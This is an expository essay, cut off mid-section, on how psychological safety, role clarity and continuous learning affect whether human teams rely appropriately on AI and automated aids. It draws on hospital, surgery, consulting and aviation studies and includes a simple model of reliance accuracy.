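# Psychological safety, role clarity and continuous learning in teams of people and AI

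## What psychological safety, role clarity and continuous learning mean in work with AI

People who work with AI systems have to decide when to follow the system, when to question it and who is responsible for the result. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people and machines work together) and organisational psychology hold that people do this well only under certain conditions. Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that members can ask questions, disagree and admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. Role clarity means knowing which tasks and decisions belong to oneself, the machine or a colleague, and who may overrule whom. Continuous learning is the training, practice, feedback and review that continue after a team starts using a system, so that people's knowledge keeps pace with it.

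A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system that depend on each other to reach a common goal. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that when an organisation calls an AI system a teammate, it must settle who has authority and responsibility, though the label does not make the system human-like. Their design principles include dividing up roles and continuing training and evaluation. They base these proposals on other people's studies, and they describe mixed evidence on whether people and AI together outperform either alone.

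### A nurse who doubts the score

Suppose a junior nurse is on a night shift, and an AI system has given one of her patients a low risk score, meaning it estimates a small chance that the patient will suddenly get worse. The patient is grey and short of breath, and the nurse thinks the score is wrong. She could respond in several ways, and a word like "challenge" can easily obscure the differences between them.

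She can override the score, which means making a decision contrary to it, by checking the patient every half hour instead of every four hours and telling nobody. She can speak up by telling the senior nurse or the doctor on call about her doubt. Or she can report the fault to whoever looks after the system for the hospital.

Overriding the score requires authority, or at least some room to act unobserved, and it changes one patient's care. Speaking up takes courage, because a senior colleague will have seen her be wrong if the score turns out to be right, but it gets a second person to look at the patient. Filing a report doesn't help anyone tonight, but it gives the hospital a chance to correct the score for similar patients in the future.

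The nurse can do any of these without the others. The quiet override is probably the easiest to overlook, because the patient comes to no harm and nobody hears of a problem. The next nurse then faces the same error without warning.

### Measuring whether people feel able to speak

The standard definition of psychological safety, from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), is "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". The belief is a property of the team, so members of one team should give similar answers about it, and answers should differ between teams. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesion because close-knit groups can be bad at disagreeing. In her earlier work in hospitals, a nurse on one team said of drug errors that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on another team in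 the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

Her scale has seven statements, which team members rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). One is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Another is worded so that a high rating indicates low safety: "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."

Edmondson gave the survey to teams in a manufacturing company, and 427 people in 51 teams answered. Managers outside each team who received its work rated its performance and its learning separately. Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with members' ratings of their team's learning and at 0.60 with the managers' ratings. The second figure is more persuasive because different people rated safety and learning. Teams with more psychological safety also performed better, but when Edmondson added learning to the regression, safety no longer predicted performance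 by itself (p = .42). In her interpretation, safety helps because people who feel safe do things such as ask for help or talk about errors.

The survey covered one company at one time, so it cannot show whether feeling safe helps teams learn or learning well helps them feel safe. Edmondson also expected learning behaviour to matter less where the task leaves little room for it, as on a machine-paced assembly line. Accepting or rejecting an AI score under a strict protocol seems to leave similarly little room, but working out why the score fails for certain patients leaves more.

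None of the seven statements is about machines, either. A ward's staff could score well on all of them and still treat doubts about the hospital's expensive new system as a nuisance.

### Measuring whether people know their role

Organisational psychologists usually measure the opposite of role clarity, which they call role ambiguity. According to QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a summary from a US workforce centre, the most common instrument is a 1970 questionnaire by Rizzo, House and Lirtzman. Six of its 14 items concern ambiguity ("I know what my responsibilities are") and eight concern role conflict, meaning incompatible demands. The Occupational Health Psychology Lab's newer *Role Stressor Scales* have six items for each. People rate statements such as "I am not sure what is expected of me at work" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researcher reverses the scores for positively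 worded items before averaging.

The nurse can have one of these problems without the other. If nobody has told her whether she may act against the score, her role is ambiguous. If her manager tells her to follow the score and the doctor tells her to use her own judgement, each instruction is clear, but she has a role conflict. If the hospital responds by adding another clear instruction, it may make the conflict worse.

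*An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* tested the 1970 questionnaire on 540 people in five samples and found social desirability bias in the answers about ambiguity but none in those about conflict. Ambiguity scores therefore need some care, because people who want to look good tend to understate how unclear their job is.

A larger gap is that the items concern the job as a whole. A nurse could truthfully report that her duties are clearly defined and still not know who may overrule the risk score. For work with AI, a useful measure would have to specify the decision, the system and the person who makes the final decision. It would also have to compare answers across the team, because two colleagues can each be certain of their roles and still disagree about them. They then lack a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task, each member's role and what each member,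 including the AI, can do.

### Measuring whether people keep learning

Among these instruments, no scale for continuous learning is as well established. The closest is the seven-item measure of learning behaviour in the same 1999 survey. One item is "People in this team often speak up to test assumptions about issues under discussion", and others cover stopping to reflect on how the work is going and seeking information from outside the team.

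Edmondson meant this as a measure of what a team does. The survey touched on training supplied by the employer in a separate scale, under support from the organisation. A hospital can run a refresher course every quarter for a ward that never discusses a missed case, while another ward holds excellent discussions about a system it was never trained to use. Continuous learning for work with AI includes both training and team discussion.

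The item about testing assumptions is also very similar to psychological safety. Edmondson checked for this with a factor analysis, which cleanly separated the learning and safety scales. Even so, the learning measure partly consists of speaking up, so some of its strong correlation with feeling safe to speak up is unsurprising.

### Trust, misuse and disuse

Most research on people and automation has focused on trust instead. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help with a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They distinguished it from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who trusts a system may still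 leave it off because there is no time to engage it.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation*. Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators undermined the potential benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

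The obvious remedy is trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust to the system's reliability. Lee and See also call for resolution, meaning that trust closely follows differences in the system's capability, and specificity, meaning that trust applies to particular functions and moments instead of the system as a whole. Suppose the nurse's risk score is right 85% of the time overall, but is very good for surgical patients and poor for patients on dialysis. If she trusts it about 85%, her trust is calibrated on average, but that doesn't help her decide which scores to doubt.

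A trusting disposition does not reliably lead to misuse. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the comparison group caught 18.7%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. To judge that, a researcher has to know when the advice was right.

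### The arithmetic of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right. Staff accept a share *a* of the right advice, and they reject and correct a share *r* of the wrong advice. Assume also that a rejected right answer becomes a wrong one, as it must when there are only two options. Then

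accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

Suppose the advice is right 85% of the time.

| How staff behave | *a* | *r* | Lost by rejecting right advice | Gained by correcting wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Challenge selectively | 0.95 | 0.40 | 4.25 points | 6 points | 86.75% |
| Challenge freely | 0.70 | 0.60 | 25.5 points | 9 points | 68.5% |

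The staff in the bottom row catch the most machine errors, but they would do much better if they accepted everything. Challenging the machine is better than accepting everything only when staff correct its errors more often than they reject its correct answers, that is, when (1 − *p*)·*r* is greater than *p*·(1 − *a*).

When 85% of the AI's advice is right, there are nearly six pieces of right advice for every wrong one, so *r* must rise by almost six percentage points to offset a one-point drop in *a*. If staff accept less than about 82% of the right advice, they do worse than if they had accepted all the advice, even if they catch every error. The rise needed in *r* grows as systems improve, reaching 99 points for each point off *a* when 99% of the advice is right.

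This sum treats all errors as equally bad, but in a hospital an unnecessary check on a stable patient takes a few minutes, while a missed deterioration may be fatal. Each term therefore needs a weight for how serious the error is, and accepting many mistaken challenges can be worthwhile. The sum also leaves out reports of faults. A report changes neither *a* nor *r* tonight, but it raises *p* later if somebody acts on it.

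How often people follow an AI's advice is a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their decisions are 100% accurate if they override only wrong advice, but 33.3% accurate if they override only right advice. In the paper's pilot study, 121 online participants judged loan applications with AI advice, and some also saw the predicted financial outcome of each choice. Those who saw the predicted outcomes tended to follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong.

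Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that reliance behaviour and decision quality should be kept separate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two sources of loss. People can follow the advice too often or too rarely overall, and they can fail to distinguish when to follow it from when not to. A manager who tells staff to be more sceptical addresses only the overall rate. Unless staff can also better distinguish right advice from wrong, they will reject more of both.

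Experimenters often use narrower measures than *a* and *r*. They ask for a person's own answer, show the AI's, and then ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines two ratios based on this procedure. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their own right answer against wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share in which they give up their own wrong answer for right advice. Both ratios exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start. This makes sense for testing whether advice changed anyone's mind, but a nurse and a score that make the same mistake still harm the patient. Unlike the two ratios, *r* includes such cases.

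*Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives an idea of real values for *a* and *r*. Participants were good at adopting right advice but poor at resisting wrong advice, and they tended to resist it even less when the stakes were higher. People who took longer over a decision rejected more advice, both wrong and right, so their *r* was higher and their *a* was lower. Whether that is a good trade depends on *p*.

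These experiments differ from work on a hospital ward. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. The measures also assume that one person receives advice and makes the final decision. That does not describe the nurse who has to persuade a doctor, and psychological safety should matter most for her.

### How each condition could change the result

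Psychological safety should raise *r* by making it easier for the junior nurse to speak up after noticing something, so that a colleague with more authority can correct the decision. It could also raise *a*, since a nurse who can ask a naive question about a puzzling score may learn that the score is right. But if team members voice more doubts, they will also voice more mistaken ones.

A small extension of the formula shows what follows. Suppose staff voice a share *v* of their doubts, whether sound or not, and that unvoiced doubts change nothing. Let *d* be the share of wrong advice that the team would correct if people voiced every doubt, and *f* the share of right advice that it would wrongly throw out. Then *r* is *v*·*d*, *a* is 1 − *v*·*f*, and

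accuracy = *p* + *v*·[(1 − *p*)·*d* − *p*·*f*]

Speaking up multiplies whatever is inside the bracket. If *p* stays at 0.85 and the team can correct half of the wrong advice but would also throw out 3% of the right advice, accuracy rises from about 87.5% when people voice half their doubts to almost 90% when they voice all of them. If the team would throw out 12% of the right advice, accuracy falls from about 83.7% to 82.3%. These numbers are invented, and real teams surely voice their stronger doubts more readily, which helps. Still, in this model psychological safety enlarges the effect of the team's judgement, whether good or bad, so it cannot by itself make a team better than its machine.

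Continuous learning should improve the judgement. Staff who find out afterwards which scores were wrong can learn where the system fails, and so doubt more of its wrong advice and less of its right advice. This is the only condition that can directly raise both *a* and *r*. But some of the information it needs has to come from people who spoke up or filed a report. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time, so there is less evidence for this effect than its importance would suggest.

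Role clarity affects whether people act on their doubts. If the nurse knows that she may order an extra check without permission, a sound doubt quickly leads to a correction. If everyone assumes that somebody else is checking the score, a wrong score can get past several people. But clarity can help or harm, depending on the rule. Staff who obey the clear rule "Always follow the score", for example, have an *a* of 1 and an *r* of 0.

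### What it would take to be a precondition

A precondition, strictly speaking, is something a team cannot succeed without. If psychological safety is a precondition for appropriate reliance, no team that lacks it relies on its AI system appropriately, and a single well-documented exception refutes the claim. A helpful factor only has to make success more likely, and even strong correlations are evidence only for the weaker claim that psychological safety helps.

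In the 1999 survey, support from the organisation, such as information, expert help and training, correlated at 0.68 with how much teams said they learned. Edmondson then examined seven teams from the top and bottom of the learning scores. Two of the four high-learning teams had inadequate support, and all three low-learning teams had adequate support. Adequate support was therefore not a precondition for learning, despite the correlation across the company. Psychological safety matched learning in all seven teams. Seven teams in one company are far too few to establish that safety is necessary, but looking for exceptions is the right way to test whether it is.

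People also confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, notes that researchers often describe trust calibration as a prerequisite for superior performance, and that conflicting results show it is not enough on its own. Those results do not refute the claim that it is a prerequisite. Refuting that would require finding teams that achieve superior performance with badly calibrated trust.

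Any claim that psychological safety, role clarity and continuous learning are preconditions also has to specify what counts as failure. A team that accepts every output of a system that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, even if its members are frightened, confused and untrained. If the standard is overall accuracy, that team succeeds without any of the three. The claim is only interesting against a harder standard, such as doing better than the system does alone or catching its dangerous errors. Psychological safety can be a precondition only where a correction has to pass through other people, because a person who works alone with an AI system and has full authority to override it has no colleague to fear.

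Whether psychological safety is a precondition depends on what happens in teams that have almost none. Edmondson's survey provides little evidence about such teams, because most of the teams in it had a fair amount of safety. The average team scored 5.25 out of 7, and a team two standard deviations below that would still have scored above 3.

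## Heart-surgery teams and consulting staff adopting a new technology

Edmondson had come across teams with very little psychological safety a few years before that survey, while studying medication errors. She expected well-led hospital units to make fewer errors, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reported that they appeared to make more. Over six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and tended to be higher in units whose staff thought well of the nurse manager's coaching (a rank correlation of 0.74). Differences in how sick the patients were did not explain this.

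The investigators could count only the errors that somebody noticed and that staff or the charts revealed. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and 16 are detected, while another makes 30 and six are detected. The first unit is safer but appears to make almost three times as many errors. Edmondson found signs of this distortion. Errors known only because staff volunteered them correlated at 0.79 with good coaching. For errors that chart review also found, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit.

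Nobody knew how many errors went undetected, so the study could not show that the open units were safer. But a manager who judges units by their error counts may punish those that report honestly. Likewise, staff may report more faults in an AI system because the system has got worse or because they have become less afraid to report.

### An operation that changed who had to speak

In *Disrupted Routines*, Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2001) applied the idea to a new technology by studying 16 hospitals that were learning minimally invasive heart surgery. In the conventional operation, the surgeon cuts through the breastbone, sees the heart throughout and clamps the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. In the new one, the surgeon works through a small incision between the ribs, and a balloon inside the aorta replaces the clamp. The surgeon can't see or feel the balloon, so other people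 in the room have to read the monitors and say what they see.

The new technology upset a well-practised division of labour. In the old operation, the surgeon gave the orders and called on the specialists at roughly fixed moments. Now a nurse, an anaesthetist or a perfusionist (who runs the heart-lung machine) had to volunteer information, some of it unwelcome, to the most powerful person in the room. *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (2000) argued that the precision of the old routines was a barrier, because the teams had to relearn how to work together.

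All 16 hospitals had excellent heart-surgery departments and received the same three-day training. The researchers conducted 165 interviews. They also built an index of success from clinical data on all 669 of the new operations the hospitals performed in their first six months, ranked the hospitals on it, and compared the seven most successful with the seven least successful.

The study of heart-surgery teams describes the learning process in four steps. First, someone, usually the surgeon, selects the team and motivates its members. Next, the team practises without a patient, for example in a full dry run. Then it tries the operation on real patients. Finally, the members review the cases and the data together before they try again.

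Hospitals varied widely in how seriously they took these steps. *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), a summary by the operations-research society INFORMS, describes two extremes from a companion study of the same hospitals. At a community hospital, the surgeon handpicked people who had already worked well together, and the trained team stayed unchanged for the first 15 cases. A nationally renowned academic centre largely picked whoever was available, and one of the four core members who had attended the training missed the first case. The surgeon there said, "I try to do something new on every case," and the team did not meet beforehand to discuss cases.

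The community hospital's team was slower than average for its first seven cases. By its fiftieth case, the operation took an estimated 132 minutes, compared with 220 minutes for the average hospital.

### Successful and unsuccessful adopters

The researchers found psychological safety during the trial operations at all seven of the successful hospitals and at two of the seven unsuccessful ones. Surgeons actively coached their teams at all seven successful hospitals and at one of the unsuccessful ones. At six of the successful hospitals, team members remembered the surgeon saying he needed to hear from them. Successful teams also tended to see the operation as a fundamental change in how they worked, while unsuccessful teams saw it as ["plug and play"](#) equipment.

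Staff also noticed how surgeons reacted to mistakes. In *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003), Edmondson describes a nurse who dropped a harvested vein graft on the floor during an operation. The surgeon said nothing and harvested another, and colleagues across the hospital kept retelling the story. Among the 16 teams, ease of speaking up correlated with successful adoption (0.55 and 0.47). Communication with people outside the operating room, such as cardiologists and intensive-care staff, correlated more strongly (0.66).

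Whether and how the surgeon invited the others to take part mattered, but the surgeon's standing in the hospital did not, Edmondson said in an interview for Cath Lab Digest's *Shortening the Team Learning Curve* (2002). In theory, staff could have spoken up even under a surgeon who didn't invite them to take part, but the researchers "just didn't see that happen". Hospital size, resources, academic status and senior management support made no visible difference either, perhaps because all the hospitals were so good to begin with.

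The findings on keeping a team together are less clear. The fast-learning community hospital kept its team together, but Edmondson and colleagues did not find that stable membership promoted success across the hospitals. The two studies also measured different outcomes, with one tracking how long an operation took and the other how far the operation became established.

### How much 16 hospitals can prove

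The researchers wrote that their sample "was too small for quantitative tests" and that their ideas "remain speculative". Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain why all seven successful teams were among the nine, out of 14, that had psychological safety. If psychological safety had nothing to do with success, that would happen only about 1% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the researchers judged psychological safety from interviews with people who could see how the adoption was going. Members of a successful programme may well remember their surgeon as more welcoming than he was. Early success may also have made surgeons more relaxed and staff more willing to talk.

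The result supports the idea that psychological safety is a precondition for success, but only weakly. All seven successful teams had it. But even if a quarter of all successful teams lacked it, a sample of seven would include none of those teams about 13% of the time. Two unsuccessful teams also had psychological safety, so it was not sufficient for success.

The balloon also differs from most AI systems. It gave no advice that the team might wrongly accept. The surgeon could use it well only if other people talked, whereas an office worker can use a chatbot alone, without telling anyone.

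### Psychological safety and AI use in a consulting firm

In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar link in office work. They surveyed 2,257 employees of one multinational consulting firm, and 55.7% said they used AI tools in their work. Most of the researchers work in industry.

Employees rated 11 statements based on Edmondson's work, such as "It is easy to ask a member of this team for help." The researchers averaged each person's ratings into one score, which measures how safe that person feels, not whether the team shares that view. Four of the statements concern team learning, for example "We take time to find new ways to improve our team's work processes", so the score also mixes psychological safety and team learning, which Edmondson's 1999 survey measured separately.

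The paper tests three separate hypotheses about AI use:

| Hypothesis | How the survey measured use | Difference for each extra point of psychological safety (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who feel safer are more likely to adopt AI | Yes or no to "Do you use AI tools in your workflow?" | 30% higher odds (13% to 49%) |
| Among users, those who feel safer use AI more often | Six steps, from "on rare occasions" to "multiple times a day" | 0.08 of a step (−0.02 to 0.18) |
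| Among users, those who feel safer have used AI for longer | Six steps, from under a month to over two years | 0.01 of a step (−0.10 to 0.12) |

Only the first hypothesis held up. The 30% refers to the odds of using AI, so the share of users would rise by less. Starting from the firm's average, one extra point of psychological safety would raise that share from about 56% to 62%. A full point is also a big difference between colleagues, since the standard deviation was only 0.61, whether the scale had seven points, as the paper's text says, or five, as its table of averages says. An employee one standard deviation above the average would have a roughly 60% chance of using AI.

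The effect is modest, although the paper's subtitle calls psychological safety "the Key to AI Transformation". AI use differed more by rank than by psychological safety, with 70.4% of directors using it but only 50% of consultants, even though the two groups felt almost equally safe. The link between psychological safety and adoption did not differ significantly by rank, experience or region.

Reich and colleagues suggest that trying an unfamiliar tool exposes people to embarrassment, while later use depends more on habit and on whether the tool helps. This explanation is plausible, and the narrow confidence intervals make a large effect on how often people use AI unlikely. The result for how long they have used it fits the explanation less well. If people who feel safe start using AI sooner, they should also have used it for longer, unless the firm gave most staff the tools at about the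 same time.

The survey cannot show that psychological safety caused anyone to adopt AI. It collected self-reports at one point in time and did not control for how useful people thought the tools were or how confident they felt with technology. Job design may matter too. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), which also surveyed 2,257 employees, found that varied work and autonomy had the most consistent links with adoption. Someone with a lot of autonomy may both feel safe and be free to try new tools.

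### Using AI and judging what it produces

Adoption rates don't measure how much right advice people accept or how much wrong advice they reject. A consultant who checks every figure and one who pastes the AI's answer straight into a client's report would both say yes to "Do you use AI tools in your workflow?"

A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues shows that people can use AI without judging well when to rely on it. The researchers gave realistic work to 758 consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) reports that on creative and analytical tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. The researchers chose another task, a business case that combined interviews with spreadsheet data, because GPT-4 could not do it reliably. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that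 on this task AI reduced the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points but raised the perceived quality of the answers.

Some consultants also received an overview of how to use the model. On the business case, they did 24% worse than consultants without AI, while those who had the model alone did 13% worse. Newer models can do much that GPT-4 could not, so this task is little evidence of where today's systems fail. But a survey would count every consultant who used GPT-4 on it as a successful adopter, regardless of their results.

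Scepticism alone doesn't enable people to judge AI output, and checking the output doesn't always do so either. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business professionals who were sceptical of AI still struggled to evaluate flawed data analyses, even when the flaws were not technical. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of the university students endorsed verifying AI output, but fewer reported getting better at evaluating its accuracy. When asked about this, one student replied, "my judgment is not yet that strong".

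Psychological safety could still help, for instance by making a consultant comfortable showing a colleague a half-finished AI analysis and asking whether it made sense. Reich and colleagues did not measure whether anyone did this or whether it caught mistakes.

### When an AI error makes colleagues doubt each other

In their *Harvard Business Review* article *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, Seth and Edmondson (2026) argue that AI errors can damage relations within a team. Jayshree Seth is a scientist at the manufacturer 3M. They use the term "trust ambiguity" to describe people losing confidence in both the system's output and their own judgement after an AI error. When a colleague makes a mistake, a team can normally ask what went wrong and settle who is accountable, but this is harder with an opaque system.

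An analyst might pass on an AI system's market estimate that turns out to be badly wrong. Her colleagues wouldn't know whether the model failed, she asked it a poor question or she didn't check the answer. They might then distrust her next estimate, even if she worked it out by hand.

The mechanism is believable but so far untested. To test it, researchers would have to measure trust among colleagues before and after they discover an AI error, preferably alongside teams that discover an equally serious human error. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether AI errors affect a team in ways that human errors do not.

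Seth and Edmondson recommend that leaders treat the introduction of AI as something for the team to learn together, encourage experiments, admit their own fallibility and agree on procedures for dealing with failures. The successful surgeons led their teams in much the same way. But a surgical team could review its cases and clinical data soon afterwards. An error in an AI-written report may surface months later or never, which limits what the team can learn from it.

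### Whether a team can have too much psychological safety

Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) argue in *The Limits of Psychological Safety* that very high psychological safety harms performance on routine tasks by distracting people from them. Their five studies cover knowledge workers, hospital nurses, employees in a biomedical start-up setting, 82 work units and a retail chain. They report that performance rises with psychological safety up to a point and then falls, and that collective accountability, meaning shared responsibility for results, can soften the fall. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli cites nurses giving medicine, who should follow the standard protocol every time.

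But the evidence for the downturn is weak. According to a detailed critique by the website Psych Safety, in the three studies that give a figure, performance starts to fall only at or above the 97th percentile of psychological safety. Between the average and that point, more safety went with better performance. The paper reports no statistical test of the downturn, and in six of its seven regressions the curve bends upwards, whereas a rise followed by a fall should bend it downwards. The site promotes psychological safety and so has an interest in the matter, but anyone can check these points against the paper. The critics concede that the retail study is stronger. It found that in stores with little accountability, more psychological safety went with worse service and lower productivity.

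Cappelli's example also leaves out what happens when somebody gives the wrong drug despite the protocol, which was the subject of Edmondson's 1996 study. Nurses should follow the protocol, but finding out why an error happened is not routine work.

*When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?* (Higgins and colleagues, 2022) found a drawback of psychological safety on a larger scale, using three years of surveys with over 170,000 responses from teachers in 545 New York City public schools. Schools were less likely to meet their federal performance targets when they had more psychological safety, and more likely when teachers felt more accountable. The best results over time came from relatively low safety combined with high accountability. But "low" here meant 2.6 on a four-point scale, so the teachers in these schools were not frightened. Teachers also mostly work alone in their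 classrooms, so they need colleagues to correct them less than surgeons do.

*Slacking Off in Comfort* (Deng, Leung and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for such costs. In a survey of 80 work groups and an experiment with 96 groups of students, psychological safety reduced people's fear of failure, which encouraged them to speak up and learn, but it also reduced their motivation to work. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers attribute the loss of motivation to weaker accountability, but they did not measure accountability. The survey also measured motivation partly by who arrived first and left last, which is a doubtful measure of good work.

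Cangiano (2026), in *How safe is too safe?*, adds a theory about the quality of what people say. He imagines a planning meeting where one officer has spotted a real flaw in the plan and another wants to raise a risk that the plan already covers. Neither knows which of them is right. Both stay silent if speaking up is personally risky, so the flaw remains. If speaking up carries no personal risk, both speak, and the meeting spends time on a settled point. Cangiano expects the losses mainly where psychological safety is very high and formal accountability is weak, though he offers this as a proposition for others to test.

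The same trade-off applies to doubts about an AI system's advice. Voicing more doubts helps a team only if enough of them are sound. A leader can influence how many are sound without making anyone afraid, for example by asking people what they saw that made them doubt the advice.

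## Airline crews with automated flight aids

For more than forty years, airlines have trained junior crew to question their captains. The training, called crew resource management (CRM), followed accidents in which someone in the cockpit saw the danger but the captain did not act on it.

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew noticed a problem with the landing gear. The captain circled for about an hour while he worked on it. The first officer and the flight engineer hinted repeatedly that fuel was running low, but the captain did not realize this until the engines began to stop. The plane crashed in a suburb more than six miles short of the runway, and 10 of the 189 people on board died.

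The US National Transportation Safety Board responded by recommending "participative management" for captains and "assertiveness training" for the rest of the crew. In 1981, United became the first US airline to launch a comprehensive programme.

### What crews learn to say and captains to hear

Early crew resource management courses borrowed from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles, according to *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a 2018 NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues. Pilots disliked the courses, and a personality score gave a captain little idea of what to do differently. Airlines gradually shifted to observable behaviours, which instructors now grade in flight simulators alongside technical flying.

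Crews are trained on the motto "what is right, not who is right." A junior pilot learns to offer information without waiting for the captain to ask, to give reasons, and to try another way if the message doesn't get through. The captain stays in charge but learns to set an open tone in the preflight briefing and to weigh several options before choosing.

In one routine, called "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot states an intended action, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. The pilot can say "I intend to turn right" or ask "Is the next turn to the right?" Asking lets someone who is unsure raise a doubt without accusing anyone.

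Before CRM, airlines expected near-perfect performance, so pilots tended to play down their errors. CRM teaches crews to expect errors and catch them before they do harm, which should make it less embarrassing to admit one. Standard procedures add role clarity by letting pilots who have never met predict each other's actions. Regular simulator sessions add continuous learning. Airline crews therefore come closer than most teams to having all three conditions.

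Hospitals, shipping companies and fire services have also adopted crew resource management (CRM). In some hospitals, a lower-ranking colleague with a checklist watches a doctor insert a tube into a large vein, and speaks up if the doctor breaks sterile procedure. CRM suits any job in which a junior person may see what a senior one has missed. Its effect on flight safety is hard to isolate, because aircraft and procedures improved over the same decades.

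Crew resource management (CRM) can matter when a machine is wrong, as a 2011 crash in the Canadian Arctic showed. As First Air Flight 6560 approached Resolute, a faulty compass gave the crew the wrong heading, although two other navigation systems indicated that they were off course. The first officer tried several times to warn the captain, who dismissed the warnings. Canadian investigators largely blamed a failure of CRM. The first officer's doubt could have saved the flight if the captain had listened, but this safeguard depended on one of the two pilots having a doubt.

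### Omission and commission errors

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied whether people notice when an automated aid is wrong. They divided automation bias into two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction or warning from the aid, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a nurse makes an omission error if she overlooks a deteriorating patient because the hospital's system raised no alert, and a commission error if she treats a healthy patient because of a false alert.

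*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each worked alone at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their plane passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. In a session with 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

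Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 65% of these, even though the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

On average, the students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions. It was actually 94% reliable at each, so overrating the aid does not explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). They seem to have treated checking as the aid's job, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

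The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. But the aid was right on 88 events, so the students who had it did only slightly better than if they had always followed it. In terms of the earlier formula for accuracy, they responded correctly to about 94% of the events where the aid was right (*a*) and about 47% of those where it failed (*r*). They gained 5.6 points by avoiding the aid's errors and lost 5.0 points on events where it was right, some of them probably through simple slips.

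Professional pilots made commission errors too. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flights of five other signs of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

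### Adding a second crew member

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a colleague helps. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, but also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Again, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

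The researchers also varied what they told the students. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group was told that they had to check, and was also given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

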